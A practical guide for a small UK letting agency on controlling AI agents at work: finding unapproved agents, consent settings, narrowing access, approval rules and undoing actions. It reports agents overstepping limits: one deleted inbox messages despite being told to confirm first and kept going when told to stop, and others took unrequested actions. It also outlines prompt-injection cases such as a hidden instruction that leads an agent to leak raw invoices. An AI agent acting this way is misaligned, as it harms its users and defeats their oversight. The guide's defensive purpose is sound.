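Simple reminders may work as well as lessons. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) found that phishing training helped by periodically reminding employees of the threat, and that employees rarely read the training material. A ten-person office can give such reminders for free, for instance by mentioning a recent phishing email at a weekly meeting.

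There is much less evidence on training people to work with agents. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, although 75.3% had felt confident they could recognise AI risks. After experiencing the attacks, more than 90% of those who recognised the risk said they had become more cautious. Li and colleagues suggest using such exercises as training, but self-reported caution is weak evidence of how people will behave a month later.

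Training may do more to reduce unapproved agent use than the phishing results suggest. People fall for phishing emails during a few seconds of inattention, which a lesson months earlier does little to prevent. Connecting an agent to a mailbox is a deliberate decision, and an employee may make it because nobody has explained that it gives the agent access to the whole mailbox. A ten-minute conversation could correct that. This is inferred from how the two mistakes happen, though, and the trials of phishing training don't test it.

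### Finding agents without security software

Whichever rule the owner chooses, somebody has to find out which AI tools staff already use. The quickest way is to ask each person what they use and what they have connected it to. Freelancers tend to disclose their AI use only when asked, which is a good reason to ask everyone directly rather than invite people to come forward.

The owner should promise beforehand that nobody will get into trouble for an honest answer, and say what will happen to the tools people name. One of the blind and low-vision professionals kept descriptions of their AI use vague for fear that details would lead to restrictions. Staff at the letting agency might do the same if the first person to declare an agent lost it that afternoon. The owner would do better to switch off dangerous access at once but help the employee find another way to do the job. The owner could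 also answer first, since bosses are probably no more likely than their staff to follow the rules.

Three other checks can find things that people forgot or preferred not to mention:

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Business card statements and expense claims | Paid AI subscriptions | Free products, and subscriptions on a personal card |
| Connected apps in the email administration page | Agents that use a connector to reach mail, calendars or files | Agents that use a password or a signed-in browser |
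| Extensions in each browser | AI assistants that staff have added to the browser | Agents built into the browser, and browsers on other devices |

The list of connected apps is the most useful of the three because it shows access, not just spending. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 both let an administrator see which outside programs staff have connected and what those programs are allowed to do. The office manager should also check shared mailboxes, where an agent can keep running after the person who set it up has left. The tenancy and accounting software may have their own lists of connected programs and keys, which won't appear in the Google or Microsoft list.

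Most entries will be ordinary software, such as a calendar tool or a scanner app, and the owner may not be able to tell from a product's name whether it contains an agent. Going through the list with each employee is quicker than researching every name, and gives the employee a chance to explain. The owner can check the browser extensions at the same visit. The owner should look only at work accounts and work devices, and tell staff about the checks in advance.

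Collecting the declarations before opening the list helps, because comparing the two gives a rough idea of how complete the declarations are. If staff declared four of the five agents on the list, they have probably also declared most of the agents that aren't on it. But if they declared only one of the five, they may well be using undeclared browser agents that no administration page will show.

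### Software that looks for agents

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free program that scans Windows laptops for unapproved agents. It looks for signs such as connections to known AI services, programs that run commands, and the settings files of AI tools. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge. It doesn't block the agent or read conversations.

The November 2026 test ran on one laptop, with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary programs. Three of the ordinary programs were "behavioural twins" of agents, which ran the same script but contacted a service with no AI. Any detector would find it hard to tell these from agents, because normal automation can also keep a connection open and run commands.

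Canale and Soulis ran the test five times. Agent Detector found each agent in most runs, but found two of them in only three. It flagged none of the nine ordinary programs. Two simpler detection rules, which looked only at how programs behaved, flagged all three twins. Agent Detector could tell the twins from agents because it also checks which service a program contacts.

Canale and Soulis warn that these results overstate how well the program detects agents. They had corrected the program after it failed on some of the same test cases, and each scan ran seconds after an agent started, when agents are easiest to identify. With only 12 agents tested, even a perfect score is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

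A separate experiment was closer to ordinary use. An agent contacted its AI service every ten seconds and closed the connection in between. Agent Detector scanned at 40 random moments and reported the agent in 15 of them (38%). It normally scans once an hour. If the letting agency's repairs agent were active during one scan each morning, Agent Detector would have about a 91% chance of catching it at least once in a five-day week (1 − 0.62⁵). That assumes the scans are independent, which may be wrong if the agent, like the scans, runs on a schedule. In the main test, regular timing made Agent Detector miss an intermittent agent in all five runs with administrator rights.

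The agent in that experiment also used Anthropic's service, which has its own range of internet addresses. Some other AI services, including OpenAI's, share addresses with unrelated websites. Agent Detector recognises those services from the laptop's temporary record of the sites it has looked up. In the tests, that record lasted no more than about five minutes, so an hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps a single connection to one of these services open.

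For a firm of ten, the bigger gap is in detecting the products that staff are most likely to use. Agent Detector ignores a browser's own connections to AI services, so it could miss an employee using Dots on the ChatGPT website. It can't detect an agent on a personal phone, or one that runs entirely on its maker's servers. Canale and Soulis designed it for laptops that a company manages with Microsoft Intune, and have not yet tried it on a real workforce. Its hourly reports can also form a record of when a person works with an agent, which is a lot of monitoring for a small office.

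An IT provider that already manages the firm's laptops through Intune could try Agent Detector as an extra check for home-made scripts. Most ten-person firms will learn more by asking staff and then reviewing the connected apps with them. They can repeat this every few months and whenever someone leaves, starting with the shared mailboxes.

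## Which account and access settings reduce the risk most for the least work?

Account settings apply even when staff forget a rule or misreport which agents they use, and an office manager can change most of the useful ones in a morning. DSIT found that 43% of micro businesses already required two-factor authentication in late 2025, up from 35% a year earlier, and that 73% of businesses of all sizes restricted administrator rights.

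The evidence for multi-factor authentication includes records from real accounts, but the case for most settings aimed at agents rests on reasoning about how they work. For example, a mail service refuses a request that a token doesn't allow, whatever the language model outputs. That reasoning is often strong, but it doesn't measure how much a setting reduces risk. The set-up times below are rough estimates for an office manager who already has the administrator login.

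### A second proof at login

Multi-factor authentication on email comes first, because anyone who can read a mailbox can reset the passwords of other services. Google and Microsoft include it in their ordinary business plans, so most of the work is helping ten people register a phone or a passkey, which takes an hour or two.

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) estimated how multifactor authentication affected break-ins to Microsoft's commercial accounts. Between April and September 2022, Microsoft's specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity and identified those that intruders had entered. Meyer and colleagues then estimated what share of all break-ins these confirmed cases represented, and divided the number of confirmed cases by that share to estimate the total number of break-ins.

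| | Accounts with multi-factor authentication | Accounts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed break-ins | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share of all break-ins | about 2.6% | about 0.2% |
| Estimated total | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of accounts broken into | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The risk falls by 99.2% (1 − 0.0079/1.0071). For a firm with ten average accounts, the chance that an intruder gets into at least one during those five months would fall from about 10% to less than 0.1%, if each account's risk is independent.

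The exact percentage depends heavily on the table's second row. Each confirmed break-in without multi-factor authentication counts as about 470 in the total, while each one with it counts as 39. If the reviewers had actually caught the same share of break-ins in both groups, the reduction would be about 90%. The accounts also were not randomly assigned, and administrators who require multi-factor authentication probably take other precautions too.

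Meyer and colleagues' other test avoids some of these problems. It looked at 7,861 accounts with multi-factor authentication where attackers had the right password and tried to use it. Multi-factor authentication stopped 98.6% of the attacks, most of which would presumably have succeeded otherwise. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases and notifications in Microsoft's app in 0.97%. Text messages still stopped more than 98% of attacks, so the paper's description of them as 40.8% less effective makes them sound worse than they are. They are a reasonable choice for an employee who won't put a work app on their phone.

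Microsoft employees wrote the paper, using data from 2022. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) still gives a figure of over 99% for identity-based attacks in general, but some attacks are designed to get round the second proof. A fake login page can pass the employee's password and code to the real site, then keep the resulting session. Microsoft's *Defending against evolving identity attack techniques* (2025) suggests adding policies that check signals such as each login's location and device. These policies are part of a more advanced product, and somebody has to maintain them.

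A passkey is a simpler option for ten people because it works only with the genuine site, so a fake page has no code to collect. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) includes passkeys and other phishing-resistant methods among the best safeguards, but gives no measured effect. The owner and anyone else with administrator rights should have passkeys first. A passkey doesn't protect a session cookie that a thief copies after login, or restrict an agent that an employee has connected on purpose.

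### A business account for the AI product

A business account lets the owner protect the AI product as carefully as work email. If the product lets staff sign in with their Google or Microsoft work account, the firm's multi-factor authentication covers that login too, and closing a leaver's work account blocks their usual way of signing in.

Setting this up takes about an hour, and the firm pays a monthly fee for each user. If two people use agents, it may need only two subscriptions, though some plans require a minimum number.

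A business account helps most when somebody leaves or the firm needs to find out what an agent was asked to do. It doesn't reduce what the agent can reach. An agent on a well-run business account can still read twelve years of mail if somebody connects it to the property manager's mailbox.

### What insurance claims can show

Some British evidence concerns Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate that covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and malware protection together. According to DSIT's evaluation of the scheme, a firm at the basic level assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

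The best-known figure is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The NCSC, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes this figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. URM Consulting's *What are the benefits attached to gaining Cyber Essentials certification?* notes that the insurance is for UK organisations with a turnover under £20 million, so firms like the letting agency can qualify.

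The 92% figure compares firms that chose to get certified with firms that didn't. The Record reported just over 31,000 certified firms among more than 5 million eligible organisations, or fewer than 1%. An owner who volunteers for a security assessment was probably more careful to begin with, and this selection effect can be large.

Suppose the certificate prevents no claims, and that careful firms make a claim in 1% of years and careless ones in 10%. If 95% of certified firms are careful, but only 30% of the others are, then 1.45% of certified firms and 7.3% of the others claim each year. Certified firms would still make 80% fewer claims. These numbers are invented, and the real mix of careful and careless firms is unknown. With these numbers, differences in which firms get certified couldn't explain the full 92%, because even if every certified firm were careful, certified firms would make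 only 86% fewer claims.

CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80%, taken from the NCSC's 2023 annual review. This comparison is fairer because the uncertified organisations held the same insurance policy. That removes differences between policies, such as coverage, but the firms may still differ in how careful they are.

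The comparison also understates the controls' benefit to some extent, because the uncertified group includes many firms that already do what the scheme asks. In DSIT's survey, 24% of businesses reported controls in all five areas, but only 5% held the certificate. Overall, the claims data suggest that the basic controls help, but don't reliably show how much. The data also predate the consumer agents of 2026, so they can't show how many agent failures the controls would prevent.

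### Which outside apps may staff connect?

The most useful setting against unapproved agents controls whether staff can connect them. Google and Microsoft now have opposite defaults for this setting.

By default, Google lets Workspace users sign in to any outside app, and the app can request access to their data. An administrator can change this in the Admin console, under "API controls", in the settings for "unconfigured" apps (those the firm hasn't reviewed). Blocking all of them also stops staff from using their Google login on ordinary websites. A better choice for a small office is to allow the ones that request only basic information (the user's name, email address and profile picture). Staff can still log in to a supplier's website, but an agent needs an administrator's approval to read their mail. If Vercel had used this setting, the employee who clicked "Allow All" would have needed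 approval first.

To cut off agents that are already connected, the administrator can mark Gmail and Drive as "restricted", which makes Google revoke the tokens of apps the firm hasn't approved. This would also cut off a scanner app or calendar tool that the office relies on, so the office manager should first review the list of connected apps and approve the ones to keep. Google offers four levels of access. "Trusted" gives an app access to every Workspace service, while "Specific Google data" limits it to the permissions the administrator selects and is nearly always the better choice for an agent.

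The whole job takes perhaps an hour, most of it spent working out what the listed apps are. Google's business editions also have an option that lets staff request an app they need. Quick answers to these requests matter, because someone who waits a fortnight may give the agent their password instead.

In July 2025, Microsoft began requiring an administrator's consent by default before outside apps can access services that include its file stores, SharePoint and OneDrive (Microsoft, 2025). It extended this default to email and Teams that autumn (Microsoft, *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs*, 2025), and to contacts and tasks from June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Firms don't need an extra licence.

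This protection has several gaps. Existing consents keep working, according to Microsoft's notices, so an agent connected in early 2025 may still have access. Firms with their own consent policy don't get the new default, and an owner may not know that an IT provider set up such a policy years ago. Staff can still connect some popular mail programs, such as Apple Mail and Thunderbird, according to Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*. Permission to read mail needs an administrator's approval but permission to send it doesn't, so an employee may still be able to let an agent send email in their name.

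The office manager can check the setting with a Global Administrator login in the Microsoft Entra admin center, under "Consent and permissions". The current default is "Let Microsoft manage your consent settings". Microsoft's instructions for that page still describe an older default, which let staff give an app access to their mailbox, so checking the setting itself is safer. Changing the setting affects only future connections, and the office manager has to revoke old ones separately.

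Both companies' settings limit only connectors. An agent that uses a typed password or a signed-in browser bypasses the consent page. Google also trusts most of its own apps by default, and neither setting covers the tenancy software.

### Giving the agent its own account

Once the owner has approved an agent, the organisation needs to decide whose account it should use. In a November summary of its annual security report, Microsoft (2026) advises giving each agent its own identity, rather than an employee's, and naming a person responsible for it.

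For the repairs agent, the office manager creates a user with an address such as "repairs-agent", gives it no administrator role and registers a passkey that the office manager keeps. The firm then directs repair requests to that address. When connecting the agent to a mail account, the office manager signs in with the new one. In Google Workspace, the agent account can have its own organisational unit, a group with separate settings, so the firm can approve the app there and block it for everyone else.

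Giving the agent its own account takes an hour or two and usually costs one more mail subscription. It keeps the agent out of the property manager's old mail, and a landlord can see from the address that an agent wrote the message. If something goes wrong, the office manager can suspend the agent account without locking an employee out. The separate account doesn't help if somebody later gives it access to every shared folder because a task failed, which is the sort of quick fix small offices make.

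The rule about administrator rights should cover people as well. In many small firms, the owner set up the system and uses the administrator login for everyday work. Microsoft's consent policies let administrators approve apps that other staff can't, so the limits described above may not stop an owner who clicks "accept" in a hurry. An agent working in that owner's browser could also change the limits. A separate administrator login, used only for settings, takes about half an hour to create, though owners may find it annoying for the first week.

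### How narrow can the access be?

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and note that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. How far a small firm can follow this advice depends on the permissions its services offer.

File access is the easiest to limit. Google has a permission that covers only the files a user selects, and an administrator can allow it while blocking apps that request access to all of Drive. If the agent's product supports this permission, the office manager can select three files and the agent can't open any others.

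Email access is harder to limit. A read-only permission stops the agent from deleting or sending messages but still lets it read the whole mailbox. Many owners want an agent that can write drafts but not send them. Microsoft's permissions allow this because the permission to read and change mail doesn't include sending. Gmail's permission for writing drafts also allows sending, so a firm that uses Gmail has to rely on a setting in the agent's product to prevent it. No permission limits the agent to one kind of message, such as repair requests, so giving those messages a separate mailbox reduces the risk more than any choice on the consent page.

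Published results on prompt injection mostly compare models and safeguards, and don't show how attack success changes when the same agent has fewer permissions. The case for narrowing permissions therefore rests on reasoning about how they limit what an agent can do, supported by incidents such as the deletion of PocketOS's database.

### The repairs agent before and after

The letting agency's case shows how much difference this can make, though the numbers are illustrative. The property manager's mailbox receives 60 emails per working day and has built up about 180,000 in twelve years. About 12 of the 60 concern repairs. The new mailbox receives only those 12 and deletes them after 90 days, or about 63 working days, so it holds about 760 emails at a time.

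The agent also loses its access to the tenancy software. Instead, the office manager exports a sheet with one row for each of the 300 homes the agency manages, showing the address, a contact number and the spending limit. The agent can open this sheet, a list of contractors and a page of instructions.

| Within the agent's reach | Property manager's account | Agent account |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 180,000 | about 750 |
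| Shared files | 40,000 | 3 |
| Tenancy records | 1,800, past and present, with identity documents and bank details | 300 rows without either |
| Kinds of action | 12: read, send and delete mail; change mail settings; read and change the calendar; open, edit and share files; read and change tenancy records; prepare payments | 4: read and send repair mail; open three files; add appointments to a repairs calendar |

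The agent can now reach about 1 in 240 of the messages. If a hostile email succeeds, the attacker can no longer get tenants' passports or old passwords, or change a contractor's bank details. Such an email is just as likely to succeed as before, because tenants and strangers can still write to the repairs address.

The ratio exaggerates the benefit because some messages are more valuable to a thief than others. The sheet still has 300 addresses and phone numbers, and a repair email may mention when a home will be empty. An attacker could also use the agent to tell tenants to expect a visit from a fake contractor. The agency could reduce the risk by leaving phone numbers out of the sheet, but then someone would have to look them up.

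Narrowing access also creates ongoing work. Somebody has to update the sheet each week, and the agent can't search old mail to find out which plumber fixed the same boiler last winter. If this takes the property manager ten minutes a day, that is about 42 hours a year. Keeping the identity documents out of reach is probably worth that time, but an owner should compare it with the time the agent saves. If the agent saves only fifteen minutes a day, the agency would do better with a web form.

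### Cards, browsers and spare computers

Some agents buy things, and others incur usage charges. A separate payment card with a low monthly limit caps what either kind can spend on it. Many business banks and card providers let customers set one up in a few minutes, often for free. If the letting agency gives its agent a card with a £250 monthly limit and nobody checks the statements, it can lose at most £3,000 a year on the card. An alert on each payment would usually reveal a problem in the first month.

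The card's spending cap has no effect on bank transfers, which is how a letting agency pays most contractors. If a thief uses a stolen key to run up a large AI bill, the cap will block the card payment, but the agency may still owe the supplier the money. A spending limit in the supplier's settings, where one exists, is better protection against that.

For agents that work in a browser, the easiest control is a separate browser profile. Each profile keeps its own login cookies, so an agent in a new profile starts signed out of everything. The employee signs in only to the sites needed for the job, such as a plumber's booking page and the repairs mailbox. This takes about ten minutes and costs nothing. The profile should not sync with the employee's usual one, because syncing can copy saved passwords and extensions into it.

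A browser profile separates websites, but not the rest of the laptop. A desktop agent with file access can still open the employee's documents, and an infostealer can copy cookies from every profile on the machine. According to Microsoft's summary, AI browsers were the first point of infection in incidents involving 57 families of malware, and malicious AI-assistant extensions had reached nearly 900,000 installations. These figures don't show how likely any one user is to have a problem, but they are a good reason not to try a new AI browser on the laptop the owner uses for banking.

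Running the agent on a separate computer is the stronger option. The office could wipe an old laptop, create a user without administrator rights and sign in only with the agent's account. This takes half a day, and the laptop must still receive security updates. It is worth doing for an agent that runs programs or installs add-ons, but most firms don't need it for one that fills in booking forms. Creating a separate user on an existing computer is less work but gives weaker protection. It normally keeps the agent out of other users' private files, as long as the agent's user isn't an administrator.

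DSIT found that 64% of micro businesses allow access only through company-owned devices. This rule keeps work accounts off home computers, which may carry malware from pirated software, but it doesn't by itself stop staff from running an unapproved agent on a company laptop.

### Removing access when somebody leaves

A leaver's access is much easier to remove if the firm has made the earlier changes. The repairs agent keeps working because it belongs to the agent account, and the office manager only has to name a new person responsible for it.

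On the last day, the office manager should:

1. remove the leaver from the firm's AI subscription
2. sign the leaver's account out everywhere and revoke its connected apps
3. do the same for each shared mailbox the leaver used
4. change the passwords and keys that the leaver knew, including any they gave to an agent
5. close the leaver's own account, once the firm has kept what it needs.

In a firm of ten, removing a leaver's access takes about an hour. Google can take 48 hours to update its list of connected apps after somebody revokes a token, so the office manager should check the list again two days later. It also helps to send a test message to the repairs mailbox. If an agent that nobody recognises replies, some access is still open. No reply is weaker evidence that access is closed, because an agent can read mail without replying.

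The evidence for this control is again reasoning about how it works, but that reasoning is hard to dispute, because a revoked token can't be used to read mail. The office manager may still miss some connections.

### What to do first

Some recommended controls are too much work for ten people. One is continuous monitoring, which ASD's ACSC and its partners call for. In DSIT's survey, 30% of businesses said they monitor users. Software can record what an agent does and raise an alert when its behaviour changes, but somebody has to decide whether each alert matters. If the letting agency received five alerts a day and each took ten minutes, checking them would take about 200 hours a year, and the office manager would probably start ignoring them. An IT provider could offer monitoring as a service, and a firm with medical or legal files may find it worth the money.

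The settings below are ranked by how much harm each is likely to prevent for the work it takes. Multi-factor authentication comes first because it has by far the best evidence and also protects against ordinary account theft. App limits come next because they are quick to set up and apply even to agents the owner doesn't know about. The order after that is a matter of judgement. A firm whose only agent works in a browser should move the separate profile up, and a firm with someone leaving this week should start with that person's access.

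| Order | Setting | What it prevents or limits | What it misses | Time and cost for ten people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multi-factor authentication, with passkeys for administrators | Logins with stolen or reused passwords | Stolen sessions; connected agents | 1–2 hours; included in ordinary business plans | Field data, strong |
| 2 | Limits on which apps staff can connect | Unapproved agents that use connectors | Typed passwords; signed-in browsers | About 1 hour with Google, less with Microsoft; no extra licence | Mechanism; one closely matching incident |
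| 3 | Removing all access when staff leave | Agents and people that keep access | Connections nobody finds | About 1 hour per leaver; free | Mechanism |
| 4 | Agent account with its own mailbox and no administrator rights | Access to old mail; confusion over who did what | Access that somebody adds later | 1–2 hours; usually one more subscription | Mechanism |
| 5 | Read-only access or selected files | Damage from mistakes and prompt injection | Misuse of what remains in reach | 1–3 hours, then weekly upkeep | Mechanism; incidents |
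| 6 | Separate browser profile | Access to other signed-in sites | Files and malware on the same computer | 10 minutes; free | Mechanism |
| 7 | Business account for the AI product | Lost history; accounts the firm can't close | Excess access to other services | About 1 hour; monthly fee per user | Mechanism |
| 8 | Capped payment card | Large card losses | Bank transfers; debts to suppliers | 15 minutes; often free | Mechanism |
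| 9 | Separate computer | Access to the employee's files and logins | Misuse of the agent's own accounts | Half a day; an old laptop or a new one | Mechanism |
| Too heavy for most | Policies that judge the risk of each login | Some stolen sessions | Agents working from a normal device | Advanced licence and regular upkeep | Mechanism |
| Too heavy for most | Live monitoring of agents' behaviour | Damage that continues unnoticed | Harm done before anyone reacts | Possibly hundreds of hours a year, or a paid service | Mechanism |

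## When does human approval help, and what can be undone afterwards?

Access limits can keep the repairs agent out of old mail and tenants' bank details, but it can still send a tenant the wrong message. Human approval lets someone stop that message before it goes out. People review requests poorly when an agent asks for approval of every action, and better when each request shows what will happen. Some mistakes will still get through, so an office also needs to know what it can reverse and how to stop an agent quickly.

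### How agents ask for permission

With per-action approval, the agent's software holds each tool call until the user approves or rejects it. A broader approval covers similar requests for the rest of the session, or for longer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex offer both. Users can also set rules in advance for each type of action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which the software blocks forbidden actions, runs allowed ones, and asks a person about the rest.

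Some products leave most decisions to an automatic check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One part looks for hidden instructions in what the agent reads. A separate language model compares the proposed action with what the user asked for. This model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could mislead it. When the check blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session it has to ask the user.

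Owners may get this check without choosing it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that the check had become the default in Claude Code. An update on 22 October said it would become the default a week later for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. An owner who picked a Claude agent in the summer because it asked before acting should find out whether it still does.

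Typing "ask me first" into the chat is much weaker than any of these settings, because the software enforces an approval setting but the language model may not follow a typed request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

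### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are for routine commands that an attentive person would approve too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they can be critical when they have something to read. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

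Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for code, which a programmer can correct before anyone uses it, but interrupting an agent doesn't undo an email it has already sent.

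In one experiment, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work with an agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

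Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product that performed best. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so people may do better in their own work. Those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. Even so, five in six testers approved the dangerous command early on, when they had little reason to be tired, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

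In Yan's experiment, which is closer to office work, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and payments. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Among them, 21% let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, 35% let it read private messages, and 88% let it phone the airport. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, because a person may be happy to have the airport called.

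Another group in the study wrote standing rules first, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which only postponed those decisions, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about.

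### Why frequent requests weaken attention

When nearly every request is harmless, clicking yes is nearly always right and lets the job continue at once, while a wrong yes may have no visible result for weeks. If one request in a thousand is harmful, someone who spends half a minute on each will work for more than eight hours to find it, and few people will keep that up.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found this pattern among people who review code written by agents. Over time they approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments. This looks more like reduced effort than earned trust, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

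Some users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the way people reviewed actions had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request had shown a command but not its effect on the files. Because these are all reports of problems, they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval ends badly.

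Asking people for approval less often does not solve this by itself. In a third group in Yan's study, an automatic check handled eight harmless actions, leaving people to decide on ten, including all seven unrequested ones. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who decided on all 18. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, but reducing them to ten did not make people alert.

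### Requests that people can judge

The information in the approval request seems to matter more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't see the problem from the request alone.

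| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

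Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, arranging the same facts around the consequence, may have helped, but with 20 people in each group the difference could be chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in a real office, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than a property manager would. Even with the best design, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

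A small firm can't redesign its agent's pop-ups, but it can have staff approve finished drafts in the mail program instead. A draft shows the recipient, the wording and the attachment, whereas a pop-up asking to "allow send message" may show none of them. The firm can also tell the agent to start each draft with a line giving the tenant's original request, which the reviewer deletes before sending. The agent could get that line wrong, so the reviewer should open the original message for anything unusual.

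### Which actions need a person

Official advice tends to favour human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises individuals to keep a person reviewing, approving and monitoring what an agent does. Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action, which it says creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run freely, but its argument fits the experiments. A small office can follow both by requiring approval only for actions that warrant it.

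The rule proposed here is that a person approves an action if any of these is true:

- staff could not reverse it themselves
- it sends something outside the organisation
- it moves money, or changes where money will go.

An agent can take reversible actions without approval, as long as each one is recorded. A person should approve any action that can't be undone, or that nobody is sure can be undone. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre similarly asks for explicit approval before an agent sends external email or deletes data. The agent's account should lack the access to take some actions even with approval, such as releasing a payment or changing the agent's own permissions.

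Suppose the letting agency's repairs agent proposes 60 actions a day, while handling four new repairs and some follow-up messages.

| Proposed action | Number a day | Can staff reverse it? | Does it leave the agency? | Does it involve money? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a repair message, or look up a home or contractor | 36 | Nothing to reverse | No | No | Runs |
| Save a draft, or add an appointment to the repairs calendar | 14 | Yes | No | No | Runs |
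| Email a tenant or contractor | 8 | No | Yes | Sometimes, within the spending limit | Property manager approves |
| Put a contractor's invoice forward for payment | 2 | Not once the owner has paid it | Yes | Yes | Owner checks it and pays |

Ten of the agency's 60 daily actions need a person's approval. In Yan's study, people who approved everything took about 8 seconds per action, so approving all 60 at that speed would take about 8 minutes a day. Reading all 60 properly would take 33 minutes, at the 33 seconds per action that Hossain and colleagues measured for their best design. If the property manager spends 33 seconds on each of the eight emails and the owner spends two minutes on each of the two invoices, the total is a little over 8 minutes, about the same as glancing at all 60. Over 250 working days, that adds up to about 35 hours, compared with 138 for reading everything.

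The property manager can review the drafts in two batches, at eleven and at three, instead of being interrupted eight times. Emergencies such as gas leaks can't wait for a review, so the repairs page should give a phone number for them. Calendar appointments also need care, because one that sends the tenant an invitation is an outgoing message.

### A new account number

Reading a payment request more carefully won't reveal a fraudulent bank account number, because nothing on the screen can show whose account it is. For example, a heating engineer's latest invoice might have the correct name, job and amount but a new account number. If a thief has broken into the engineer's email account, the message may even come from the right address. The agent copies the number into its summary, and the payment looks correct to the owner.

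Replying to the email or calling the phone number on the invoice could reach the thief, so the owner should call a number the agency had before the change, kept somewhere the agent can't edit. Asking the engineer to read out the new account number is better than reading it to them and asking if it's right. An incoming call doesn't confirm the change, even if the voice is familiar. The agency should hold the payment until somebody has made the call and noted the date.

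If contractors change their details twice a month and each call takes five minutes, the agency spends two hours a year on calls. The call works because someone who controls a contractor's mailbox usually doesn't control the contractor's phone. It also protects against the same fraud when no agent is involved. An automatic check is a poor substitute because the user did ask to pay the engineer.

### What an undo button can't reach

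*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully reversing an agent's action: somebody must have saved the earlier state in full, the person who wants it back must be able to restore it without anyone else's permission, and nobody outside may have seen the change or acted on it. A moved appointment in the repairs calendar can meet all three. An email to a landlord fails the third as soon as it arrives, even if the sender deletes it from the sent folder.

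Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for developers appeared irreversible. Nearly half of all the actions were software engineering, where most work is easy to undo. Under the rule above, 17% of the repairs agent's actions need a person, mostly because the job involves writing to people.

People also disagree about what is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI help, the new rating matched the draft for 75 and was more severe for 67. Such disagreement is a good reason to treat doubtful cases as irreversible.

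Restoring a file can erase later work. In tests on small text files, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had somebody else change it afterwards, and then restored the saved copy. This removed both the agent's edit and the other person's work. At the letting agency, the office manager should restore an old version under a new name and compare it with the current file before replacing anything.

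### Backups that somebody has tried

Version history, which most online file services include, is the quickest way to reverse a bad edit to one document. But the old versions are stored in the same account as the document, so an agent or intruder that can permanently delete the document can delete them too.

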